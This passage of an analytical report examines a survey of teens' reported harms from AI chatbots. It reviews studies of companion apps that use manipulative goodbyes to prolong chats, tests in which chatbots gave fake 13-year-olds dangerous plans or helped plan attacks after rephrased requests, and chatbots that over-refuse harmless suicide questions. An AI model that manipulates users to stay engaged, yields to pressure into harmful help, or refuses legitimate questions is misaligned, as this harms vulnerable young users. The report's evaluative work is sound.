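The shares in the second column add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.

The hint worked best. People who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent about 16 times as many messages as those who got a neutral goodbye. That multiple is large mainly because hardly anyone answered the neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 82 seconds to the chat. Much of the effect came from curiosity and none from enjoyment. A second experiment with 1,160 adults found the same effect whether people had chatted for five minutes or fifteen.

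Of the 250 people who wrote back, about 43% replied politely, even though three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. One person whose chatbot companion described grabbing their arm offered to come back after eight that evening.

People resented some tactics, but others kept them chatting longer. In a final experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 74 for the grabbed arm, 70 for the claim of need, 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the hint. The difference between the hint and the neutral goodbye was not statistically significant, although people rated the hint as more manipulative. A survey like Hinduja and Patchin's probably picks up clumsy tactics much better than subtle ones, because a teen is more likely to remember a chatbot that tried to stop them from leaving than one that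 hinted it had more to say.

The participants were adults with an average age in the forties, and De Freitas and colleagues list adolescents as a subject for later research. Teenagers might be easier to keep in a conversation, as the researchers suspect, or they might be more used to such tricks. The study also paid participants and told them to say goodbye, so people who leave for their own reasons might be harder to delay.

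A minute and a half of extra chatting also doesn't show that anyone formed a habit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats.

How often would a teenager get one of these replies? De Freitas and colleagues found goodbyes in 11.5% of real conversations on Flourish and 23.2% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If 37.4% of goodbyes got a manipulative reply, then between 4% and 9% of conversations would contain one. At the lower rate, the chance of at least one in 30 conversations is

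1 − (1 − 0.115 × 0.374)³⁰ ≈ 0.73

or 73%. This is a rough estimate, because it combines different apps and treats every conversation as independent. Still, a teen who chats with a companion app every day would probably see such a reply within a month or so.

This can't confirm the 23.1%, because most teens use ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots, which De Freitas and colleagues left out. General-purpose chatbots can behave similarly, at least in a romance. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study was dating a companion on ChatGPT. When he said he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Manipulation may also occur outside goodbyes. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the screens and menus of five popular companion apps and found many dark patterns (designs that steer users against their own interests), along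 with features borrowed from games.

### How a warm style affects young teens

Evidence from adolescents concerns the way a chatbot talks, which is milder than a plea. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15 online. Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In both, the chatbot encourages the student to talk to the group.

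The "relational" chatbot writes like a friend. It tells the student "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime", and ends by saying it is proud of them. The "transparent" chatbot mentions that AI has no feelings and refers to what many students experience or research shows.

Among adolescents, excluding those who wanted neither chatbot or were unsure, 66.8% preferred the relational one, 13.8% preferred the transparent one, and 19.4% liked both equally. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, but 53.4% also picked the relational chatbot, compared with 28.8% who picked the transparent one. The adolescents also rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

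| Adolescents' average rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |

Every difference except the one in helpfulness was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues concluded that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, and that transparency might therefore reduce attachment with little loss of helpfulness. This conclusion is too strong, because the average gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust, and a nonsignificant result doesn't show that two things are equal.

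Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had more stress and anxiety, and worse family relationships, than the few who preferred the transparent one. On an anxiety scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, they scored 51.3, which is close to average, while those who preferred the transparent chatbot scored 44.9, which is less anxious than average. Because the researchers questioned everyone only once, the results can't show whether stress makes a warm chatbot more appealing.

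A warm style isn't manipulation by itself, and a nervous 12-year-old may well need encouragement. But "I care" encourages adolescents to believe that the chatbot cares about them, which is probably false, and they trusted the chatbot that said it more than the other one. If that chatbot later asked for a secret or recommended a subscription, they might be more likely to comply. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, and nobody in the study chatted with either program. The study also didn't include a friendly chatbot that said plainly that it was an AI. The transparent chatbot was rather stiff, so some of its lower ratings may be due more to its tone than to its openness about being an AI.

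### How training could produce clinging

A companion chatbot can say "please don't leave me" without anyone having written that line into the app. Suppose a company tests two kinds of goodbye on its users and keeps whichever leads to more messages. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the goodbye with a hint led to 3.60 messages and the neutral one to 0.23, so the company would keep the hint. Its engineers might see only that the new version led to more messages, without ever reading the replies.

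Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model for approval. People compare the model's replies, and developers adjust it to make the preferred kind more likely. If those people were like the adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study, who chose the relational chatbot almost five times as often as the transparent one, the model would learn to say that it cares. But some tactics, such as describing the chatbot grabbing the user's arm, get more messages from users while putting them off the app. Training for approval should tend to remove these tactics, while training for engagement could keep them.

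Parts of this explanation have some support. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) write that training on human feedback can make chatbots too agreeable. They also describe XiaoIce, a Microsoft companion chatbot that has talked with more than 660 million people. Its makers optimized it for long-term engagement and measured the number of turns per conversation, so at least one large company aimed for longer chats. Neither point shows that such training leads to manipulative goodbyes.

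Other explanations fit the audit equally well. Developers may have instructed their companions to keep users talking. Language models also learn from novels and fan fiction, which often feature lovers who beg someone to stay, so a model playing a lover might beg even if training never rewarded it. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open. But the tactics probably don't depend on a companion gradually learning a particular user's weak spots, because in the audit they appeared after only four exchanges with a new user.

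*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes Flourish's clean record as a sign that manipulation is a design choice. The record shows that a companion app can operate without manipulation, but not that the other companies chose to manipulate users, since they may not have checked whether their apps do. Unlike most of the others, Flourish offers a single supportive companion instead of a large cast of characters, is a public benefit corporation, and sold no premium extras at the time. With only one such app, there is no way to tell which of these differences explains its record.

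The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that understanding of how AI manipulation works is limited. Researchers could test whether training explains it by rewarding only one of two copies of a model for longer conversations, then saying goodbye to both a few hundred times and comparing their replies.

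## Encouragement of risky, illegal or self-harming acts

In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, 18.7% of chatbot users (about 390 respondents, or 11% of all teens surveyed) reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to do something unethical or illegal. Between 13% and 15% of users (271 to 313 respondents, or 8–9% of all teens surveyed) reported that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The range probably comes from separate questions about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, since a single question would have given a single number.

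### What "encouraged" could mean

At least four different events could lead a teenager to report encouragement.

A chatbot might be the first to suggest a harmful act. For example, a boy might complain that his math teacher humiliated him, and the chatbot might suggest spreading a rumor about her. Most people will picture something like this when they read the survey's figures.

A chatbot might also support a plan the teen already had. For example, the boy might say he will spread the rumor, and the chatbot might call it fair payback.

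A chatbot might also supply information without urging a teenager to act on it. For example, a girl might ask how to leave the house at night without waking her parents, and the chatbot might tell her. She may remember the exchange as help with something she shouldn't have done.

Finally, the encouragement might be part of a story. For example, a teen writing about a bank robbery might ask the chatbot to play the gang's leader, who tells the hero to stop being a coward and pick up the bag. Stories like this are common enough to matter. In the keystroke study described earlier, 21% of young users had typed something violent to a chatbot, a figure that includes fiction.

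Hinduja and Patchin can't separate these events because they had only the teens' answers, not the conversations. The two published accounts also describe the self-harm result differently. Florida Atlantic University wrote that chatbots had "encouraged" such behavior, while Gallagher wrote that users "were exposed to messages promoting self-harm or suicide". A girl who asked for the lyrics of a bleak song could have been exposed to such a message without the chatbot encouraging her to harm herself.

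"Unethical or illegal" is also broad. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, a report on a child-safety test of 11 apps, describes one app that walked a stressed student through the answers during a live exam. Cheating like this would fit the question, and it is surely much more common among 15-year-olds than serious crime.

A single conversation can also contain several of the events. apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* tested 18 models with simulated children. In most failures, the models started with empathy and caution, then gradually accepted the child's view of the problem and helped with it a few messages later. This suggests that agreement and information are more common than unprompted encouragement. But the simulated children seem to have raised the harmful subject in most scenarios, so the test had little chance of catching a chatbot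 that raised it first.

### Tests from 2025

Since real conversations are private, most of the evidence on what chatbots write comes from researchers who pose as teenagers and grade the replies.

For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened three ChatGPT accounts with the ages set to 13. One fictional teen was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers used 20 prompts for each teen and talked to ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o, for up to two hours per account. ChatGPT gave a harmful answer, meaning one that could lead to injury or unsafe behavior, to 45 of the 60 prompts.

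The 53% figure that made headlines comes from a separate test. The group sent each prompt 20 times to OpenAI's API, which lets other software send text directly to a model, and 638 of the 1,200 responses were harmful. Education Week (2025) mistakenly attributed all 1,200 responses to chats with the fake teenagers. None came from the teen accounts, so the 53% doesn't measure how often ChatGPT failed users registered as 13-year-olds.

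The 53% also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Only 36 of the 60 ever drew a harmful response from the API. Those 36 prompts produced 720 responses, so the harmful share among them was

638 ÷ 720 ≈ 0.89

or 89%. The other 24 prompts never drew a harmful response in 20 attempts. If the group had added ten more prompts of that safe kind, the headline figure would have been 46%. The test is good evidence that GPT-4o would reliably answer certain questions it should have refused, but the percentage has no meaning apart from the list.

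More prompts succeeded in the teen accounts than through the API, 45 compared with 36. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suspects that hidden instructions in the ChatGPT app made the model more compliant. A simpler explanation may be that the researchers tried again when ChatGPT refused. They often got an answer by claiming that the question was for a friend or a presentation, which a determined 13-year-old could also do.

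Nearly all the prompts were requests, so the test mainly measured what information chatbots gave when asked. Offers to continue come closer to encouragement. Of the 638 harmful responses, 297 included such an offer, which is about a quarter of all 1,200 responses. Education Week described all of these offers as encouraging further harm, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate said only some did.

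O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reviewed more than three hours of the chats for the Associated Press article *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. ChatGPT typically warned against risky activities and then gave detailed, personal plans for them. It also frequently shared a crisis hotline. OpenAI did not directly address the findings but said it was working on better ways to detect distress.

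After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate compared it with GPT-4o on 120 prompts. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies and GPT-4o gave 52, according to Patient Safety Learning. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate 21st May 2026* (2026) cites these results, 53% and 43%, as evidence that the newer model was less safe. This evidence is weak because the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points if the replies are independent, which is larger than the difference itself. According to the meeting notes, the same questions were used in *Fake Friend*, where GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 53%. GPT-4o's rate therefore changed by about 10 points between the two tests, as much as the two models differed in the later one.

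Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes the group's next test, which it ran with CNN. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys took ten chatbots through 18 scenarios in which the user seemed to be planning an attack, such as a school shooting. They graded 720 responses.

ASIS International reported that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time, and Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of responses.

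Gizmodo found the test limited in scope and statistical rigor, but those limits matter less for differences this large. If Claude can turn down most of these requests, a chatbot that grants all of them does so because of choices its maker could change. The test is little help in understanding the 18.7%, though, because hardly any of those teens could have been planning an attack.

Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab tried less extreme conversations for *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). Testers posed as teens with signs of conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis, and talked to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Meta AI based on Llama 4. They used teen accounts for all of these except Claude, which did best in the test about violence but whose terms require users to be adults.

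All four did well when a tester made a single, explicit statement about suicide. They generally expressed concern, suggested telling a trusted adult, and gave a crisis line such as 988, which anyone in the United States can call or text. They did much worse in long conversations where the signs appeared gradually.

One tester, playing a student who couldn't concentrate or finish anything, proposed leaving school for a semester. Meta AI agreed that a break might be what the student needed and asked, "Where do you think you will go first?" In a similar conversation, Claude expressed more concern with each message and urged the student to talk to a counselor or parent. Meta AI's reply is a clear example of a chatbot agreeing with a teen's own plan, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts were not designed to measure.

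According to Klein (2025), in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Meta responded that the testing took place before important safety updates. OpenAI objected that the assessment ignored safeguards such as notifying parents when a teen is in acute distress. Common Sense Media had listed parental notification among the things it didn't evaluate. It and OpenAI can both be right, because ChatGPT may miss a warning sign in its reply and still have a system that alerts a parent.

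### What has improved since

Companies have since replaced these models. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that responses falling short of the company's standards for users in distress had dropped by 65–80%. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with new versions of GPT-5.6 (*GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026).

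The older results are still more useful for interpreting the survey. Hinduja and Patchin probably surveyed the teens in May 2025, when ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-4o, so *Fake Friend* tested roughly what those teens had been using. Parents who want to know about today's chatbots need newer tests.

Researchers at Crisis Text Line, a text-message crisis service, reviewed the evidence up to the summer of 2026 in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that chatbots had become much better at responding to direct statements about suicide but still struggled when a user hinted, joked or revealed things a little at a time, as adolescents tend to do. In one study, chatbots responded inappropriately to hints at least 20% of the time. Companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones and rarely offered crisis resources unless the user asked.

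The review also describes the opposite failure, in which some chatbots refuse to answer harmless questions, such as what suicide is. In another study, only 4% of replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention advice, perhaps because developers had made the models too cautious. A student who has a health assignment or is worried about a friend may get nothing useful from such a chatbot.

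Several groups have tested newer models. Mpathic, a company that AI labs pay for advice on sensitive conversations, had clinicians design role plays about suicide (Axios, *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026). *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) simulated six people in a suicidal crisis, two of them teenagers. KORA simulated children aged 10 to 17. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) simulated only teens aged 13 to 17.

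| Test | Chatbots | Conversations | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mpathic | Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 300 | Better with explicit risk than with subtle signs |
| Liao and colleagues | Replika, three Character.AI characters, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 960 | From 1.4 to 17.4 harmful behaviors per conversation |
| KORA | 11 apps popular with children | 1,144 | 47% of conversations failed |
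| Mock and colleagues | 18 chatbots, through their APIs | 32,555 | 43.3% of safety checks failed, or 24.9% with instructions for teen users |

Liao and colleagues counted harmful behaviors, such as glorifying suicide or playing down the danger, across 20 exchanges with each chatbot. The companion apps averaged 15.1 per conversation and the general-purpose chatbots 5.0. Grok averaged 12.0, the same as the companion character with the lowest average. Without Grok, the general-purpose average falls to about 2.7, with GPT-5.5 at 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 1.4. The choice of product therefore matters more than the category. When the simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, the companion apps became much more likely to glorify or facilitate suicide.

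Mock and colleagues studied how a teen's behavior affects a chatbot's replies. Twelve clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, and an AI model played the teen. When the chatbot reached a certain point, such as refusing a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teen. The teen accepted the refusal in one copy, rephrased the request in another, and applied emotional pressure in a third. The copies were identical up to that point, so any later difference came from the teen's response or from chance.

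After teens pushed back, failures on diagnosis, medication and drug use rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and more than 80% of the chatbots got worse. Common Sense Media had seen an example a year earlier, when Meta AI suggested that a tester might have disordered eating and then dropped the subject as soon as the tester blamed an upset stomach.

The researchers also ran every conversation with added instructions that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and avoid emotional dependence. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But in conversations where these risks came up, chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time and to self-harm about 75% of the time. Such instructions seem to work much better for getting a chatbot to hold back than for getting it to detect something the teen hasn't stated.

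GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 look fairly safe in one of these studies, while chatbots in general look bad in the other, at least partly because the studies scored replies differently. Liao and colleagues mostly counted harmful things a chatbot wrote, so a bland reply that ignored the crisis might not be flagged for its behavior. Mock and colleagues also counted missing or late help as failure. Newer models appear to have become better at avoiding dangerous replies than at recognizing when someone needs help. Of these two problems, only dangerous replies resemble what the survey asked about.

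The AI answers in Google Search share this weakness with chatbots. Common Sense Media (2026) found that they repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis.

### How many teenagers get such replies

A test with a simulated teen shows that a chatbot can produce a certain reply, but not how often real teenagers receive it, because the researchers decide what the teen writes. KORA acknowledges that the child in its tests was an AI and that a low score isn't proof of harm to any child. Zuromski and colleagues found no evaluation that had examined real conversations between chatbots and young people.

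To estimate how many teens receive harmful replies, we would need to multiply the share who raise a dangerous subject by the chance that the reply is harmful. The tests give a rough idea of the chance, but nobody has measured the share. It is possible to work backward, though. In the part of *Fake Friend* about self-harm, 44% of the replies were harmful, according to Zuromski and colleagues. If x is the share of users who asked one such question, and 14% of users received a harmful reply, then

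x × 0.44 = 0.14

which gives x ≈ 0.32. Nearly a third of all chatbot users would have had to ask about self-harm or suicide. The share could be lower if they asked several different questions, or if some chatbots raised the subject themselves.

That seems too high. In RAND's survey from early 2025, only about 8% of 12- to 17-year-olds had ever asked AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. About the same share of teens, 8–9%, told Hinduja and Patchin that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Some teens ask about self-harm out of curiosity, and Hinduja and Patchin found far more emotional use than RAND did. Even so, the 13–15% probably includes many dark stories, loose readings of the question and untrue answers, along with real cases.

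### From a reply to an injury

Suppose that 13% of users really did receive such a message. Many readers will take that to mean that chatbots are injuring large numbers of teenagers, but getting from the message to an injury takes several more steps:

1. A chatbot sent a teenager a message that encouraged a harmful act.
2. The teenager took the message seriously, and not as a joke or part of a story.
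3. The message made the teenager more likely to act than they would have been without it.
4. The teenager acted.
5. The act injured the teenager or someone else.

The survey covers only whether the chatbot sent the message. There is some reason to think teens would take it seriously, since adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study rated a warm chatbot as more trustworthy than a plain one. But those adolescents were reading about a problem with a group project, and a teen might be more skeptical of a chatbot that recommended breaking the law.

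People mainly disagree about whether the chatbot's message changes what a teen does. Teens who bring up suicide with a chatbot are often in danger already, so some of them would have hurt themselves whatever it replied. Much of the information that ChatGPT gave the Center for Countering Digital Hate is also available through a search engine. Imran Ahmed, who runs the group, told O'Brien and Ortutay that a chatbot is more dangerous because it turns the information into a plan for one particular person, who may see it as a trusted companion. That is plausible, especially for a teen who is undecided, because a chatbot can express agreement in a way that a list of search results can't.

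Chatbots might also prevent some injuries. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study of students who used an AI companion, 3% of whom reported that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The students were all adults, and people can be wrong about what stopped them. Still, anyone who counts reports of encouragement as evidence of harm should also count these reports as evidence of benefit.

Nobody knows how many teens went on to act. Roughly 290 respondents reported encouragement of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. If, hypothetically, one in ten of them took it seriously and it led one in ten of those to act, about three people would have acted. The real fractions could be much higher or lower. A large share of teens could receive such messages while very few come to harm, but in a country with millions of teenage users, even a very small fraction could mean many injuries.

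A chatbot can also contribute to an injury without encouraging anything. Common Sense Media and Zuromski and colleagues worry that teens who feel understood by a chatbot will put off getting help. The survey's question about encouragement would not capture these cases, because the teen would see the chatbot as kind.

Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young chatbot users to see whether their risk of suicide rose or fell. They propose asking high-risk adolescents several times a day about their mood and whom they have turned to, and linking the answers to their chat transcripts. This would show whether a bad reply came before or after an adolescent got worse, but not whether the reply caused it.

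### The deaths of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer III

Two lawsuits have tried to establish these steps for a single person.

Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025 at age 16. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts and had offered to write a suicide note. Zuromski and colleagues present both allegations as fact, without naming him. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

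Both accounts can be true. The Associated Press saw ChatGPT give the fictional teens warnings, hotlines and dangerous plans in the same conversations. It's also hard to tell from a count of referrals whether they helped. In one set of interviews that Zuromski and colleagues cite, none of the adults who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis had used a crisis line, even though the chatbots had suggested it.

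Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company that year, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death, O'Brien and Ortutay reported.

Researchers describe the chatbot's role in his death differently. Liao and colleagues write that it encouraged him to kill himself, while Zuromski and colleagues write that it discussed suicide with him extensively and didn't encourage him to talk to his family or a professional. Teenagers answering a survey from memory are unlikely to distinguish encouragement from a failure to help more consistently than researchers do.

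Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle his mother's lawsuit, so no jury decided how much the chatbot had contributed to his death.

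## Who reported more harm, and how far the answers can be trusted

In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, 47.1% of chatbot users reported at least one of the 13 harms. Florida Atlantic University once described this figure as a share of all the teens surveyed, which would mean that 78% of users reported a harm.

The rates for single harms are further evidence that the 47.1% who reported at least one harm are a share of users. The most common harm was an uncomfortable request for personal information, which 32.3% of users reported, so the total is about one and a half times the top rate. The ratio was similar in a 2023 survey by Hinduja and Patchin, where 56.3% of cyberbullied teens reported the most common of 18 kinds of mistreatment and 87.2% reported at least one. If the 47.1% were not a share of users, the total among users would be 78%, almost two and a half times the top rate. That could only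 happen if the chatbot harms overlapped far less than such experiences usually do.

The university has applied a percentage to the wrong group before. Galoustian (2025), in *Cyberbullying in Any Form Can Be Traumatizing for Kids*, wrote that nearly 90% of teens had experienced some form of cyberbullying. The figure was 87.2% of the 2,697 teens, out of 5,005 surveyed, who had already reported being cyberbullied. Hinduja and Patchin had warned in the original paper against applying it to all young people. As a share of everyone surveyed, it is 47%, coincidentally close to the figure in the chatbot study.

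### Why a longer list gives a higher total

The share of people who report at least one harm can only go up when researchers add a harm to the list. Suppose that each harm happens to 5% of users, independently of the others. With five harms on the list, the share with at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

and with 13 harms it is

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49

so the total more than doubles although no single harm has become more common. Real experiences overlap, which makes the total rise more slowly.

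If Hinduja and Patchin had left the request for personal information off the list, the total would have been between 23.1%, the share who felt manipulated or pressured, and 47.1%. It would have been near the lower end if most teens who reported such a request reported nothing else.

The total also gives equal weight to a girl who found a chatbot biased and a girl whom a chatbot encouraged to hurt herself. The rates for single harms are therefore more useful, and they are easier to compare with other surveys, which use their own lists of harms.

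### Which teens reported more harm

Thirteen-year-olds, boys, heterosexual teens and white teens reported more harm than others. Florida Atlantic University gave no figures for these differences, so their size is unclear. Thirteen-year-olds were especially likely to report uncomfortable requests for personal information, pressure to reveal secrets, and encouragement of risky, illegal or self-harming acts. Hinduja and Patchin called the result for heterosexual teens counterintuitive, because earlier research had found that LGBTQ+ youth face more risk online. They want it studied further.

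The harm rates are shares of users, so a group can't rank higher just because more of its members have tried a chatbot. But its members may use chatbots differently. Boys were more likely than girls to give every reason for use, from entertainment to romance, so they may have had more kinds of conversation that could go wrong. However, this evidence comes from the same questionnaire, and if boys were quicker to say yes, they would have reported both more reasons and more harms. By contrast, RAND's survey in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* found that more girls and young women than males had sought advice from chatbots when upset.

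There is better outside evidence that younger teens use chatbots differently. Maheux and colleagues analyzed keystroke records and found that sexual, romantic and violent themes were especially common among younger users. A 13-year-old who mostly writes stories with a chatbot has more chances to get a disturbing reply than a 17-year-old who mostly uses one for chemistry.

Some groups may also use riskier products. In Liao and colleagues' simulated crises, companion apps behaved far worse on average than general-purpose chatbots, so a group that prefers companion apps should experience more harm. The university didn't give harm rates for each product, which we would need to check this.

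Teens also differ in what they notice and what they are willing to report. A 13-year-old may find it creepy when a chatbot asks for a birthday, while a 17-year-old used to sign-up forms types it without thinking. Sexual orientation is harder to report than age. Hinduja and Patchin needed parents' consent for their 2023 survey, and a gay teenager who worries that a parent might see the screen may tick "heterosexual", so any harm they report is counted in the heterosexual group. *Youth Risk Behavior Surveillance*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), lists unwillingness to disclose sexual identity among the limitations of the CDC's own school survey. Such misreporting could easily hide a difference between the groups, but it would have to be very common among the worst-affected teens to reverse one.

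None of these explanations obviously accounts for the higher rates among white teens.

### Joking and careless answers

Some of the answers may also be false. Robinson-Cimpian (2014), in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, uses the term "mischievous responders" for young people who give extreme, and potentially untruthful, answers to multiple questions. For example, a boy who thinks the survey is silly might report that chatbots have spied on him, blackmailed him and told him to rob a store. Robinson-Cimpian warns that such respondents often distort comparisons between groups of adolescents. Careless respondents instead click through without reading, often because they get paid for finishing.

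To catch both kinds, researchers can ask about something that doesn't exist. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, a guide to protecting survey data, describes a 1970s survey in which 4% of people reported using a fictitious drug. In Norway, researchers asked nearly 12,000 young people about an invented drug, Zetacyclin, and those who claimed to have used it also reported unusually heavy use of heroin and LSD. A few false reports hardly change the figure for a common drug, but they can make up a large part of the figure for a rarely used one such as heroin.

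Paid online panels of people who sign themselves up seem especially prone to this. In Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 12% of adults under 30 on such a panel and 24% of adults who identified as Hispanic claimed to hold a license to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its own probability panel the same question a month later, 3% agreed. Pew suspects that some people claim to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions and earn the reward.

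Pew studied adults, and teenagers invited through their parents may answer more or less reliably. But Hinduja and Patchin probably recruited their respondents in a similar way, and false answers inflate estimates most for rare experiences, such as being encouraged to self-harm.

Two of the four group differences fit this explanation. Boys and younger teenagers reported more harm from chatbots, and the same groups gave more implausible answers in a Finnish school survey. *Adolescents with same-sex interest* excluded students who claimed both to suffer from six of eight physical problems at school, such as noise, dirt and bad chairs, and to brush their teeth less than once a week. This removed 1.6% of boys and 0.4% of girls in the younger group, and 0.6% of boys and 0.1% of girls in the older one.

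Hinduja and Patchin's other two differences, that heterosexual teens and white teens reported more harm, are the opposite of what false answers should produce. The Finnish students with implausible answers were more likely to report same-sex interest, and according to *Family Characteristics, Transgender Identity and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescence*, some adolescents exaggerate their problems and also falsely claim to belong to minorities. People who click at random have a similar effect, because they make up a larger share of a small group than of a large one. Both kinds of false answer should have made LGBTQ+ teens and racial minorities look worse off than they are.

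Teenagers who carelessly clicked the first option every time could in theory produce all four differences, but only if 13, male, white and heterosexual were listed first and "yes" came first on the harm questions. In the 2023 survey, the scale for each kind of cyberbullying started with "never".

### How much false answers could change the rates

Suppose that a share f of users tick every harm on the list whatever has happened to them, and everyone else answers honestly. If the survey finds a rate r for some harm, the true rate t among the honest users satisfies

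r = f + (1 − f) × t

and therefore

t = (r − f) / (1 − f)

The low end of the reported range for self-harm and suicidal thoughts is 13%. With 5% false answers, the corrected rate would be (0.13 − 0.05) / 0.95 ≈ 0.084, or 8.4%.

| Harm | Reported rate | True rate if 5% tick everything | True rate if 10% tick everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 13% | 8.4% | 3.3% |
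| Felt manipulated or pressured | 23.1% | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Uncomfortable request for personal information | 32.3% | 28.7% | 24.8% |
| At least one of the 13 | 47.1% | 44.3% | 41.2% |

False answers can distort some of the survey's figures much more than others. If 10% of users ticked every harm, the figure for self-harm would be about four times too high, while the total for all 13 harms would barely change. The 10% is only an illustration, because the survey's rate of false answers is unknown.

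Only 9% of users reported that a chatbot was biased, so at most 9% can have ticked every harm. That makes 9% the maximum for f, slightly below the value assumed in the last column. But some jokers might have skipped a dull item like bias and ticked only the alarming ones, and this limit doesn't apply to them.

False denials distort the results much less than false reports of harm. If 10% of users answered "never" to every question to finish sooner, a reported 13% would mean a true rate of 0.13 / 0.9, or 14.4%, among the rest. Some teens surely hide bad experiences out of embarrassment, but many would have to do so to offset a small number who reported harm as a joke.

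### The 2025 cyberbullying survey

Hinduja and Patchin probably asked the same teenagers about chatbots, sexting and cyberbullying. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Cyberbullying Rates Continue to Climb* (2025) describes the center's fifth national survey, of about 3,500 English- or Spanish-speaking teens aged 13 to 17, with quotas for age, race, gender and region. *Cyber Bullying Statistics for 2026* (2026), a post by swif.ai, which sells device-management software to schools, puts the exact number at 3,466 and dates the survey to May 2025. The chatbot and sexting studies also had 3,466 respondents each, and three separate samples are unlikely to have the same total.

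If so, the three studies can't confirm one another. In the cyberbullying results, 36.6% of boys and 28.6% of girls had been targets in the previous 30 days. In the sexting results, about 55% of boys who had sent sexts reported sextortion (threats to spread their images), compared with about 40% of girls, and heterosexual teens more often reported that someone had shared their images without consent, according to Dolan. Boys who exaggerate all their answers would appear in all three sets of results, which could explain the apparently consistent pattern.

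The result for boys was unusual for these researchers. Most of their earlier surveys had found boys and girls equally likely to be targets, swif.ai reports, and girls made up 57.5% of the cyberbullied teens in their 2023 sample. However, Florida Atlantic University's *Study Uncovers 'Sextortion' Prevalence in Teens* reports that boys in an earlier sample of 5,568 students were more likely than girls to be victims of sextortion.

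The result for sexual orientation seems to have reversed. Florida Atlantic University's *Nationwide Study on Teen ‘Sexting’ Has Good News, Bad News* reported that non-heterosexual students were about twice as likely as others to believe that someone had passed on their image without permission. That comparison may be based on all students, while the 2025 figure seems to be based only on those who had sent a sext. Since non-heterosexual teens send more sexts, both results could be true.

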